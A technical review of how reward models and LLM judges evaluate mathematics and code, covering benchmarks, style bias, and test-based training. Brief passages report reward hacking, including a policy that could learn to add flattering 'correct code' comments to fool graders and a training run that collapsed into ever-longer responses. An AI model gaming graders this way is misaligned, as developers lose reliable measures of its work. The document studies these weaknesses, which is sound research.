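For each reward model, the RewardMATH paper drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem from a policy and tracked the accuracy of the solution that the reward model scored highest as the number of samples grew. It compared this curve with that of a perfect selector and called the gap the degree of over-optimisation. This is roughly the share of the possible improvement that the reward model fails to deliver. For a policy trained on mathematics, it was 0.99 for Oasst-RM, 0.78 for ArmoRM and 0.60 for InternLM2-7B.

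RewardBench's design explained 3% of the variation between reward models in this gap (r² = 0.03), while RewardMATH's explained 94%. For a second, general-purpose policy, the figures were 1% and 80%. Oasst-RM beat another reward model, Beaver, by 95.1% to 60.4% on RewardBench's mathematics, but when each chose from 64 solutions, Oasst-RM chose correctly 26.2% of the time and Beaver 29.6%.

RewardBench fails partly because it compares different types of grader and underrates process reward models. Among the nine graders that score whole responses, the published results give an r² with best-of-64 accuracy of about 0.32 for RewardBench and 0.92 for RewardMATH. RewardMATH has an advantage here because it uses the same problems as the best-of-64 selection test. However, the degree of over-optimisation also correlated strongly with selection results on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance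 exam.

The evidence on training is weaker. When Kim and colleagues trained the mathematics policy against ten of the reward models, final accuracy ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%. On 500 problems, sampling error is about two points either way, so many of these differences could be noise. They also found that averaging over pairs predicted training results better than the all-or-nothing rule, which suited selection, where only the top response counts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), by another group, found that accuracy had a weak positive correlation with policy performance, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

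### What mathematics-specific training adds

The shortfall could mean that a single score is a poor way to judge mathematics, or that chat reward models are trained on the wrong data. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence for the second explanation. Its reward models, built at Nvidia, also output a single score and use a Bradley-Terry loss. They differ from chat reward models mainly in their labels and starting model.

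The team took about 350,000 mathematics problems and sampled four solutions to each from 14 language models, so that no single model's writing style would be associated with correctness. A program labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. The reference answers came from GPT-4o-mini rather than an answer key, so some labels must be wrong.

The matching program might reject some correct answers. To limit the effect of this, the team ranked the solutions with an existing mathematics reward model, then sampled from the highest-scoring correct ones and the lowest-scoring incorrect ones. They added short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems, because models often answer such questions briefly, and included solutions from AceMath's own language models. Each problem had six solutions. If k are correct, the loss averages over all k(6 − k) correct-incorrect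 pairs.

Liu and colleagues built AceMath-RewardBench from seven mathematics and science test sets. Eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem. The reward model then chose from eight solutions drawn at random from these 64, and the team averaged the results over 100 draws.

| Selector | Average accuracy, best of 8 | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B (general) | 61.3% | 34.0% |
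| Skywork-Reward 8B (general) | 62.3% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-7B (general) | 62.5% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (general) | 62.8% | not given |
| Majority voting | 65.0% | not applicable |
| AceMath-7B | 67.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (mathematics) | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B | 69.5% | 68.9% |
| Perfect selector | 77.2% | 100% |

*The Skywork-Reward 8B scores come from two versions of the model.*

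All four general reward models did worse than majority voting, which doesn't evaluate the reasoning at all. The source of the training labels is likely part of the explanation. Skywork-Reward trained on a great deal of mathematics, but most of its labels came from ArmoRM, whereas AceMath's came from comparing answers. A simple lack of mathematics in the training data therefore doesn't explain the result, and neither does size, since AceMath-7B beat a general model nearly four times as large.

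AceMath also tested changes to its 7B model one at a time. Using a different mathematics model as the starting point, sampling solutions at random, or replacing the loss each lowered the average score by at most 0.6 points, and every version still beat majority voting. All the versions used answer-based labels and started from a model trained on mathematics, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

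Separate evidence suggests that the starting model matters. On the harder test sets, the AceMath team found that additional training data barely helped reward models of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters but did help those of 14 and 32 billion. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the ability to solve mathematics problems and RewardMATH scores across eight open language models. A model that cannot solve a problem may miss errors in a proposed solution, whatever labels it was trained on.

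The AceMath results probably overstate how good its reward models are somewhat, because four of the eight language models that wrote the test solutions also wrote solutions used in training. But Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, built by another company, scores within about a point of AceMath-72B on both benchmarks. Even AceMath-72B achieves only 37% of the improvement over majority voting that a perfect selector would. On RewardBench's original mathematics pairs, AceMath-7B scores 92.6%, six points below ArmoRM.

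## RM-Bench, which sets writing style against correctness

RewardBench's mathematics pairs let a reward model find the right solution by recognising who wrote it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removes that clue by taking both responses from the same language model. It then varies the style of each response to measure how well a reward model identifies the correct one and how easily better presentation leads it to choose the wrong one.

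### One right answer and one wrong one, in three styles

The mathematics items use competition problems from MATH, and the code items use programming tasks from HumanEvalPack, which also supplies RewardBench's code pairs. Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o responses to each problem, checked the mathematics against reference answers and the programs with unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect response for each problem. They dropped problems where GPT-4o's responses were all correct or all incorrect. This left 529 mathematics items and 228 code items. The benchmark also has chat and safety items, and the four domains count equally in its overall scores.

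One task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The correct program treats halves as a special case. The incorrect one calls Python's built-in `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 14. The longer versions of the incorrect answer include text that wrongly describes `round` as doing what the task requires. A grader who doesn't know Python's rule has to run the program to catch the error.

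GPT-4o's usual style is detailed and uses Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues had it strip out the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Each item therefore has three correct and three incorrect versions, which form nine pairs:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
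| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell holds the reward model's pairwise accuracy for that combination, and each of the three scores is the average of its three cells. The correct response has the more elaborate style on Easy, and the wrong response does on Hard. A reward model unaffected by style would score the same on all three, while one whose ratings were based only on style, with more elaborate responses rated higher, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

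On Normal, a response's length is almost no help in telling whether it is correct. Concise mathematics solutions average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when wrong, and the Markdown versions average 720 either way. Length varies much more between styles in mathematics than in code, where responses grow only from about 500 tokens to about 660 because much of each response is the program. GPT-4o wrote the plainer versions and may have introduced or removed errors in a few, although Liu and colleagues report that annotators verified the responses in every domain.

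### How the reward models of 2024 scored

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. These averages flatter it on code and mathematics, because they include safety items, on which it was right 95.7% of the time. The scores by domain are lower:

| Reward model | Mathematics: Easy / Normal / Hard | Code: Easy / Normal / Hard |
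|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 / 65.9 / 28.4 | 75.9 / 56.9 / 30.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 76.2 / 60.2 / 43.0 | 69.0 / 60.5 / 48.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 75.5 / 71.6 / 67.0 | 76.3 / 50.0 / 22.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | 64.9 / 68.2 / 67.4 | 76.3 / 56.6 / 37.1 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 88.1 / 50.9 / 13.9 | 83.9 / 50.6 / 15.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on the Nectar dataset | 32.1 / 47.8 / 63.6 | 44.0 / 49.1 / 55.4 |

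Skywork-Reward's score of 28.4% on Hard is far worse than guessing because style led it to prefer the wrong solution. It could judge correctness in mathematics to some extent, since it was right 65.9% of the time when the styles matched, but style usually outweighed correctness when the two conflicted.

The damage this does depends on how the reward model is used. When it chooses among several samples from one language model, most of the samples share a style, so the task resembles Normal. During training, however, a policy can drift towards the polished wrong answers that Hard contains. Liu and colleagues warn that current reward models may misguide policies in these domains.

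The reward model trained on Arena votes behaves much like a model that judges only style. It was at chance when styles matched and right about one time in seven on Hard, as one would expect if voters miss many errors and prefer the better-presented answer. The Nectar model instead prefers plainer mathematics solutions, which gives it 63.6% on Hard even though it can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions on Normal. A good Hard score is therefore little evidence that a model can judge correctness unless its Normal score is good too.

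Reward models judge code less accurately than mathematics even when style doesn't conflict with correctness. Nemotron's 60.5% was the highest Normal score on code among the reward models tested. With 228 items, the sampling error is two or three points, so many of the other models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing. ArmoRM scored 96% on RewardBench's code pairs by spotting planted bugs, whereas RM-Bench's programs are separate attempts at the task.

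The two InternLM2 models show that a 2024 chat reward model could judge mathematics with little regard to style. Their accuracy fell to 22.8% and 37.1% on Hard code, so their resistance to style in mathematics did not extend to code.

### A separate score for correctness

One proposed remedy is to score correctness separately. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward rates each response on several attributes, including correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues plotted correctness ratings against verbosity ratings for the concise and the plain detailed versions. If the model separated the two attributes properly, correct responses would get high correctness ratings at any length. This happened only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the ratings of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily.

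The plot pools responses to different problems, so it could hide a small advantage for correct responses within each problem. Nemotron's Normal scores of about 60% suggest that there is one. Any advantage is small partly because the model learned to rate correctness from HelpSteer2, which contains almost no code.

### A weak link to trained policies

Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench scores predict training results. They used four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, and the policies trained against them under identical settings. The correlation between the reward models' scores and the policies' improvement on mathematics, code and safety tests was r = 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and r = 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

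The correlation of 0.55 is suggestive at best. It accounts for about 30% of the variation, and the p-values match what twelve data points would give, one for each policy in each domain. If so, mathematics and code contribute four points each. The mathematics tests also include BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning. Liu and colleagues used Hard scores for mathematics and safety but Normal scores for code, because programs tend to share a style. This is a sensible reason, but with so few points, another choice could have changed the result. They also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores gave larger gains in best-of-N selection on both MATH problems and Python exercises.

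### What better-checked preference data changed

Scores rose sharply in 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reached 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard when trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1% when trained from Qwen3 8B. Both versions are ordinary scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the improvement must come mainly from the data and the starting models.

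The team took its 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all of them involving machine-written text, and curated them in two stages. The first stage went through fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Annotators labelled some pairs with the help of search engines and language models. To judge code, they had a language model run it and verify the result.
2. Language models labelled many more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
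3. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
4. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar ones from the pool to label in the next round.

The second stage was automated. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified labels. They then kept a pair from the remaining pool if its original label agreed with that model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or a panel of language models. In the first stage, a third of the prompts were about coding and 7.5% were about mathematics.

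This procedure partly answers the objection that labellers can't see errors, because it gives them something close to a checker. An experiment on the first round supports this. The starting reward model averaged 71.0% across several benchmarks. Labels from annotators who only read the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Giving annotators guidelines written for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them use the tools as well raised it to 3.2. Labels from language models without human examples added 0.1. The averages cover much besides code and mathematics, but they suggest that checking improves a reward model more than collecting more opinions does.

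It also kept the cost down. Fewer than 500,000 pairs needed a human label, and each label took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

### How much of the gain is in code and mathematics

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports its RM-Bench results by difficulty, averaged over the four domains. Because the domains count equally, these averages still imply a minimum score for mathematics and code. Even if the Llama version scored 100% on chat and safety, it must have averaged at least 90% on mathematics and code at the Normal level and 73% at Hard. No reward model in the 2024 tests scored close to that. For the Qwen3 version, the minimums are 71% on Normal but only 40% on Hard, so it may still prefer well-presented wrong answers to correct ones in these two subjects.

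JudgeBench scores are available by subject. The Llama version judged 50 of 56 mathematics pairs and 33 of 42 coding pairs correctly, and the Qwen3 version judged 46 and 31 correctly. These two versions are much closer here than on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where they are 16 points apart. The model trained on all of HelpSteer3's preferences judged 46 mathematics pairs and 28 coding pairs correctly.

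Pooled scores also leave open whether the new models recognise correctness better or merely care less about style. A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose that when styles match, the correct response's lead over the wrong one varies from item to item like a bell curve with mean c and standard deviation 1, and that the more elaborate style is worth a fixed amount s. Then

Easy = Φ(c + s), Normal = Φ(c), Hard = Φ(c − s),

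where Φ is again the share of the standard bell curve below a value. It follows that

c = Φ⁻¹(Normal) and s = ½ [Φ⁻¹(Easy) − Φ⁻¹(Hard)].

| Reward model, all four domains | Easy / Normal / Hard | Correctness, c | Style, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 / 74.7 / 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 92.1 / 80.0 / 54.0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 / 85.7 / 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
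| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 / 95.0 / 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |

Both c and s improved, but the gain in c accounted for most of the improvement on Hard. The Llama version would score about 84% on Hard with the new c and the old s, compared with about 61% with the old c and the new s. INF-ORM, the strongest earlier open reward model, was much larger than the 2024 Skywork model and somewhat better at recognising correct responses, but style influenced its scores just as much.

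### Whether the high scores reflect overfitting

RM-Bench draws on public problem sets that many developers use to generate training data, so contamination is a real possibility. The Skywork team removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for runs as short as five tokens, had a language model review the matches, and found no further contamination. These are the developers' own checks, and matching runs of tokens can miss problems that have been reworded or given new numbers. The large gap between the Llama and Qwen3 versions, which trained on the same pairs, also needs an explanation, because Qwen3 8B is better at mathematics.

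Tests that alter the wording are another way to check for overfitting. On *reWordBench*, reward models' accuracy sometimes fell significantly below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult chat subset, and it also helped with other kinds of change.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied ten changes to RM-Bench items and measured the effect on 26 reward models. Five altered the prompt, such as by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the responses, such as by using synonyms, adding length or translating them. The effect is the average fall in the model's confidence in the correct response, σ(r(correct) − r(wrong)), divided by the standard deviation of the change in confidence.

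On chat items, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 lost confidence significantly under six of the ten changes. Its confidence fell by 0.45 standard deviations with synonyms and 0.55 with translation. The Qwen3 version, despite its lower RM-Bench scores, lost confidence significantly under only two. The difference would be consistent with the Llama version having fitted the benchmark's wording too closely, though a model that starts out very confident also has further to fall. Evidence from outside RM-Bench is also mixed. According to *Patterning in Practice*, a 2026 paper on removing style bias, Fein and colleagues (2026) found persistent biases, including one for length, in five reward models, some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

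Mathematics and code looked much steadier than chat or safety in the audit, and Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains. The result suggests that rewording seldom makes a reward model's judgement of mathematics or code worse, but it is no evidence that the judgement was good. Confidence cannot fall far if it is low to begin with, so a model that guessed at random would pass the audit perfectly. FsfairX, the reward model they single out as exceptionally steady on code, had got only 54.1% of RM-Bench's code pairs right when styles matched.

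### Removing style bias without new labels

If style bias comes from the training pairs, developers might remove it by changing how much each pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning in Practice*, using a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs from the 2024 Skywork collection. They sampled many small variations of the trained network's weights and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. These covariances estimate how the three benchmark losses would change if a given pair counted for more.

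With the estimates in a matrix χ, they chose a target change in the three losses, dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for worse results on Easy and better ones on Normal and Hard. The weight of training pair j is then

ρ_j = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)_j,

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ and α, here 250, sets the strength. About 5% of pairs got a negative weight, and for these the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Then they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

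Overall accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The effect differed greatly by domain; on chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. The next table gives c and s for mathematics and code, calculated the same way.

| Domain and training data | Easy / Normal / Hard | Correctness, c | Style, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original | 88.7 / 60.6 / 21.4 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
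| Mathematics, reweighted | 77.3 / 58.4 / 35.2 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Code, original | 73.0 / 52.2 / 29.1 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Code, reweighted | 73.2 / 52.9 / 29.4 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

In mathematics, reweighting cut the influence of style by nearly half but left the model no better at recognising a correct solution. Based on these numbers, removing style bias would raise Hard accuracy only to the Normal score, about 60%. Reweighting had no effect in code. Wang and colleagues also tried setting a separate target for each domain, with the largest for code. This raised Hard accuracy in mathematics to 44.1%, but the gain in code was 2.1 points, less than its standard error of 2.2.

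In the rounding task, the Markdown version adds comments inside the program and the concise version puts several lines into one, so the style changes affect the code as well as the prose around it. The preference for elaborate code may therefore differ from the preference for length that reweighting reduced in chat. The Normal score of 52% is a more basic problem, because a reward model that can't tell a working program from a broken one will still be guessing after its style bias is removed.

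The study used RM-Bench as both the target and the test, which favours its method. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first target and by 4.3 with the finer one. Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM (2026), which suppresses features inside a trained reward model that respond to Markdown. SteerRM needs no retraining, and in its main configuration its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points. Like this study's method, it can remove a distraction but cannot teach the model to find errors.

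### Graders that reason before they score

The best scalar model of 2025 outscored LLM judges on RM-Bench as a whole, although the judges can reason before giving a verdict. That model, the Llama version of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, averaged 92.8%, compared with 83.9% for the strongest version of RM-R1 and 82.7% for J1-Llama-70B, another trained judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also combined the language models it had used for labelling into a panel, which averaged 89.0%.

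The ranking changes when only correctness counts. On JudgeBench, the panel scored 87.8% and the Llama version 80.0%. In mathematics, the scalar model judged 50 of 56 pairs correctly, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged 49 at its highest effort setting. In coding, the scalar model judged 33 of 42 pairs correctly, and o3-mini judged all 42. These judges all date from 2025, and judges built on the language models of late 2026 should be stronger.

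## Judging programs by reading them and by running them

Chat reward models judge a program only by reading it, though a grader can also run it. On RM-Bench's code pairs, the best of those tested in 2024 scored about 60% when the two programs matched in style. Experiments with LLM judges show how much running the code adds, and some newer reward models learn from test results so that they can judge programs without running them.

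### A bug that is hard to see

The Python function below should return True only for prime numbers, but it contains a mistake.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    """Return True if n is a prime number."""
    if n < 2:
        return False
    divisor = 2
    while divisor * divisor < n:
        if n % divisor == 0:
            return False
        divisor += 1
    return True
```

The loop tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors of n, and it can safely stop once a divisor's square is greater than n. But it also stops when the square equals n, because the comparison uses `<` instead of `<=`. The function therefore accepts the square of every prime, such as 4, 9 and 25.

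| Input | Correct answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False |
| 2 | True | True |
| 7 | True | True |
| 10 | False | False |
| 15 | False | False |
| 9 | False | **True** |

A tester who tried only the first five inputs would conclude that the function works. The input 9 exposes the error. The loop tries 2 but stops before trying 3, because 3 × 3 is not less than 9. Random inputs are a poor way to find this bug, since the function is wrong for only 25 of the numbers from 1 to 10,000. Ten random inputs from that range would all give the right answer about 97.5% of the time.

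A careful reader can also find the bug by checking the case where the square equals n. The sensible names, opening description and tidy layout don't help, because the correct version has them too.

### Annotators with and without a code interpreter

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested LLM judges on much harder programs. These judges pick the better of two responses, and developers use them to evaluate chatbots and produce preference labels. The team took 310 problems from the competition part of APPS. Each pair contained the dataset's reference solution and an incorrect program, which they got by sampling from a 2023 version of GPT-4 until a program failed.

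Four annotators read the programs without running them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were simply asked to select the better text, while two popular set-ups, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, used more elaborate methods. The four annotators preferred the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs.

The team's own system first uses a language model to decide whether running code would help. If so, OpenAI's code interpreter writes tests for each program, runs them and reports a conclusion. A language model then chooses between the programs, given both reports. This raised the score to about 71%, whichever annotator the system was built on. The team reused the same runs of the system across annotators, and the system fell back on the original annotator for only 0.2% of the pairs, so the similar scores do not independently confirm each other.

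Guessing would score 50%, so something led the annotators that read the programs to favour the failing ones. It could be a preference for GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote the failing program in every pair, just as authorship and correctness always go together in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. An annotator that can't judge correctness but picks GPT-4's program 62% of the time for its style would score 38% here, as ArenaHard did. It would score 62% on pairs where GPT-4 was right and the person wrong, and 50% on an even mix. The low scores therefore show that any ability to recognise a working program was too weak to overcome whatever other preference the annotators had, not that they were drawn to errors.

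Findeis and colleagues describe the style differences as slight. In their example pair, both programs repeat the first few digits of a number and add one to them if the result is too small. The reference solution starts by replacing Python's input function with a custom reader, while GPT-4's program reads its input in the ordinary way. They suggest that the annotators may have favoured text like their own, a known bias of LLM judges, but they did not test this. All four annotators were OpenAI models, so they may also have shared GPT-4's misunderstandings of the problems.

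The same kind of annotator, based on GPT-4-class models, scored above 97% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the only difference is a planted bug and authorship gives no clue. Adding the interpreter lowered those scores by up to nine points, possibly because the tests introduced noise. On the APPS pairs, GPT-4o did no better with OpenAI's standard tools, which include an interpreter, and improved only within the team's step-by-step procedure.

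Even that procedure got 29% of pairs wrong. It has to write its own tests and can miss the input that exposes a bug, as the students who judged APPS programs with a code runner did. Some of its apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. The team kept sampling until a program failed, so if a test suite wrongly rejects correct programs, one of them could have been labeled "incorrect".

Zhuo and colleagues also found that most graders became more accurate when they could see the output of the programs they were judging, but a minority became less accurate. They used 4,700 votes from BigCodeArena to test how well graders predict people's preferences between programs.

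### Comments and names that change the verdict

The APPS pairs can't separate the effect of style from that of other differences between the two sources. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, isolated the effect of style by changing how programs look but not what they do. They collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages, all written by people for beginners' contests, and removed the comments. Six LLM judges then reasoned about each program and labelled it correct or incorrect, before and after each of six changes. The next table gives GPT-4o's results for Java.

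| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 63.3% | 74.9% |
| Comment that says "correct code" | 91.8% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| Comment that implies an expert author | 87.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.8% | 55.8% | 70.3% |
| Comment that implies a beginner author | 80.1% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Comments that describe the wrong task | 59.8% | 78.5% | 69.2% |
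| A function that the program never uses | 81.5% | 58.8% | 70.2% |

The wrong-task comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by 26.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell further, from 54.8% to 25.1%.

Across judges and languages, the claim of correctness made verdicts more lenient, and the random variable names usually did too. The expert comment had a weaker effect in the same direction. Comments that described the wrong task or implied a beginner made verdicts stricter. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight made Gemini 2.0 Flash much more lenient with Python. Its rejection rate for incorrect programs fell from 64% to 47%.

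The averages in the table change much less than the separate columns, because most of the changes make the judge stricter or more lenient toward correct and incorrect programs alike. With the wrong-task comments, GPT-4o rejected more of both, so its average accuracy fell by less than six points. The shift still matters when a grader compares two programs and only one has a flattering comment. A policy in training could learn to add such comments to everything it writes.

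Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict. This modestly reduced the effects of the changes, but accuracy on the unchanged programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge could not run its tests, so it had to predict their results from the code.

All these graders were LLM judges. The closest evidence for scalar reward models is in *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026). On a test consisting mainly of buggy programs paired with repaired versions, three strong general models (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward and Athene-RM-70B) scored 87% to 89%. The same models scored only 52% to 64% on a second test, which pairs correct and incorrect programs after altering them with tricks known to fool graders. Paul and colleagues don't report scores for the second set without the tricks, so harder programs may account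 for part of the gap. The results are still strong evidence that general reward models share the weakness Moon and colleagues found in LLM judges.

LLM judges had no advantage in the first test, where they marked each program separately. One eight-billion-parameter judge scored 53%. Paul and colleagues attribute the lack of advantage partly to marks too coarse to separate similar programs. On JudgeBench, where o3-mini did so well on code, judges see both programs at once.

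### Reward models trained on test results

Developers can run the programs in a reward model's training set and label them by their test results instead of using preference labels. The trained model still scores new programs only by reading them.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, built such a model in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 124,000 programming questions and proposed around 20 tests for each.
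2. A stronger coding model wrote a program for each question. The team deleted every test that this program failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left.
3. The team sampled 16 programs for each remaining question and ran the tests.
4. They formed about 300,000 preference pairs from the results and trained a reward model on them with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

If s_i and s_j are the shares of tests that two programs pass, the first becomes "chosen" and the second "rejected" when

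s_i > 0.8, s_i > s_j + 0.4 and s_j > 0.

The last condition excludes programs that fail every test, often because of a small syntax error or a missing package. The first condition doesn't require a perfect program. The faulty prime function passes five of its six tests, a rate of 0.83, so it could be the "chosen" example under this rule.

Zeng and colleagues had several reward models choose from 16 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and averaged nine scores from four families of coding benchmarks.

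| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Average of the sampled programs | 30.6% |
| One program, taking the likeliest token at each step | 40.9% |
| InternLM2 (general) | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 41.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B (general) | 42.5% |
| AceCodeRM, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% |
| AceCodeRM, built on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.7% |

The general reward models could judge correctness to some extent, since the programs they picked were correct more often than the average sample. But their picks were little or no better than a single program generated by the second method, which needs no reward model and uses only a sixteenth as many samples.

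AceCodeRM scored only half a point higher than the smaller Skywork-Reward when both were built on the same family of language model. Most of the six-point advantage in the other AceCodeRM row came from a starting model that had seen far more code. Test labels may have helped, but their contribution appears much smaller than the six-point advantage suggests.

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used stricter labels. A program is "chosen" if it passes every test and "rejected" if it fails at least one. The programs come from a policy partway through reinforcement learning, so they range from poor to good. The rejected examples also include programs that look correct but solve the wrong problem. Zhu and colleagues compared the resulting reward model with AceCodeRM and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model from 2025. The next table combines their results with those from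 the two tests by Paul and colleagues.

| Source of the score | Buggy and repaired pairs | Pairs altered to mislead | Best of 8 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (general) | 87.3% | 57–58% | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 62–63% | 40.5% | 33.2% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 72–75% | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| Running the tests | not applicable | not applicable | not given | 37.0% |

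*The last two columns average four coding benchmarks. The policy scored 25.0% before training.*

By 2025, the general reward model had caught up with AceCodeRM and was slightly ahead of it in selection, but it produced the weakest policy when used as a training reward. Ranking the three reward models by the policies they trained gives the same order as ranking them on misleading pairs, but not the same order as on ordinary pairs. Reward hacking would explain this, though three models are too few to establish the pattern. In a longer run with more problems, the policy trained on Skywork-Reward-V2 collapsed as its responses kept getting longer.

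Part of CodeScaler's lead in training comes from safeguards around the reward model. Zhu and colleagues gave zero reward to any response without a single block of valid Python, and converted all other scores to positive numbers with ln(1 + e^z), where z is the raw score. Skywork-Reward-V2 didn't have these safeguards in the main comparison. With them, the policy trained on its scores averaged 32.0%, so the safeguards account for less than a third of the nine-point gap.

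CodeScaler also beat the tests themselves as a reward, by 1.6 points with this policy and 4.2 with a larger one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer-grained scores. If every program in a group fails, a pass-or-fail reward scores them all the same, so training can't favor any of them, whereas a reward model still ranks them. The gain can't come from judging correctness more accurately than the tests, because CodeScaler learned correctness from tests.

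Zeng and colleagues had mixed results when they replaced tests with a reward model, AceCodeRM, in training. Starting from a general chat model, training on AceCodeRM gave 51.5% and training on tests gave 50.9%. Starting from a code model without instruction tuning, AceCodeRM gave 49.1% and tests gave 52.3%. They suspect that reward hacking caused AceCodeRM's lower score there.

Speed is another reason to score code without running it. CodeScaler chose among programs about as well as CURE, a method that writes and runs eight tests for each problem. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem, while CURE took 3.20.

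Some systems with similar names do run code. CodeRM-8B, from *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), writes unit tests and selects programs by majority vote over the results, so its success isn't evidence about scalar scores. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) surveyed open models and found that most code reward models available in September 2026 score only finished programs, though it identified two that score individual steps.

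### When the tests are wrong

Test results can be wrong because the tests themselves are flawed. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found such flaws in two well-known benchmarks. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, 11.3% of problems had unstable tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, some solutions already accepted as correct failed the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they checked. This can happen when a problem has several valid answers but the test suite stores only one.

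Tests written by language models have more errors. In the AceCoder project, filtering cut about 2.26 million proposed tests to 1.38 million. The reward model averaged 47.7% in the best-of-16 comparison when trained with the filter and 45.2% without it. But the filter relies on a single program for each question, and that program can be wrong. If the stronger coding model had written the faulty prime function, the filter would have deleted the test for 9, the only one of the six that exposes the bug. It would also have kept a mistaken test that lists 9 as prime.

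Zhu and colleagues measured how test quality affects training by training the same policy on two sets of problems, with the tests as the reward. The policy averaged 37.0% with DeepCoder's 24,000 problems, which have verified tests, and 33.5% with nearly twice as much data from KodCode, whose tests are machine-made. The problems also differ between the two sets, so the gap isn't due to test errors alone.

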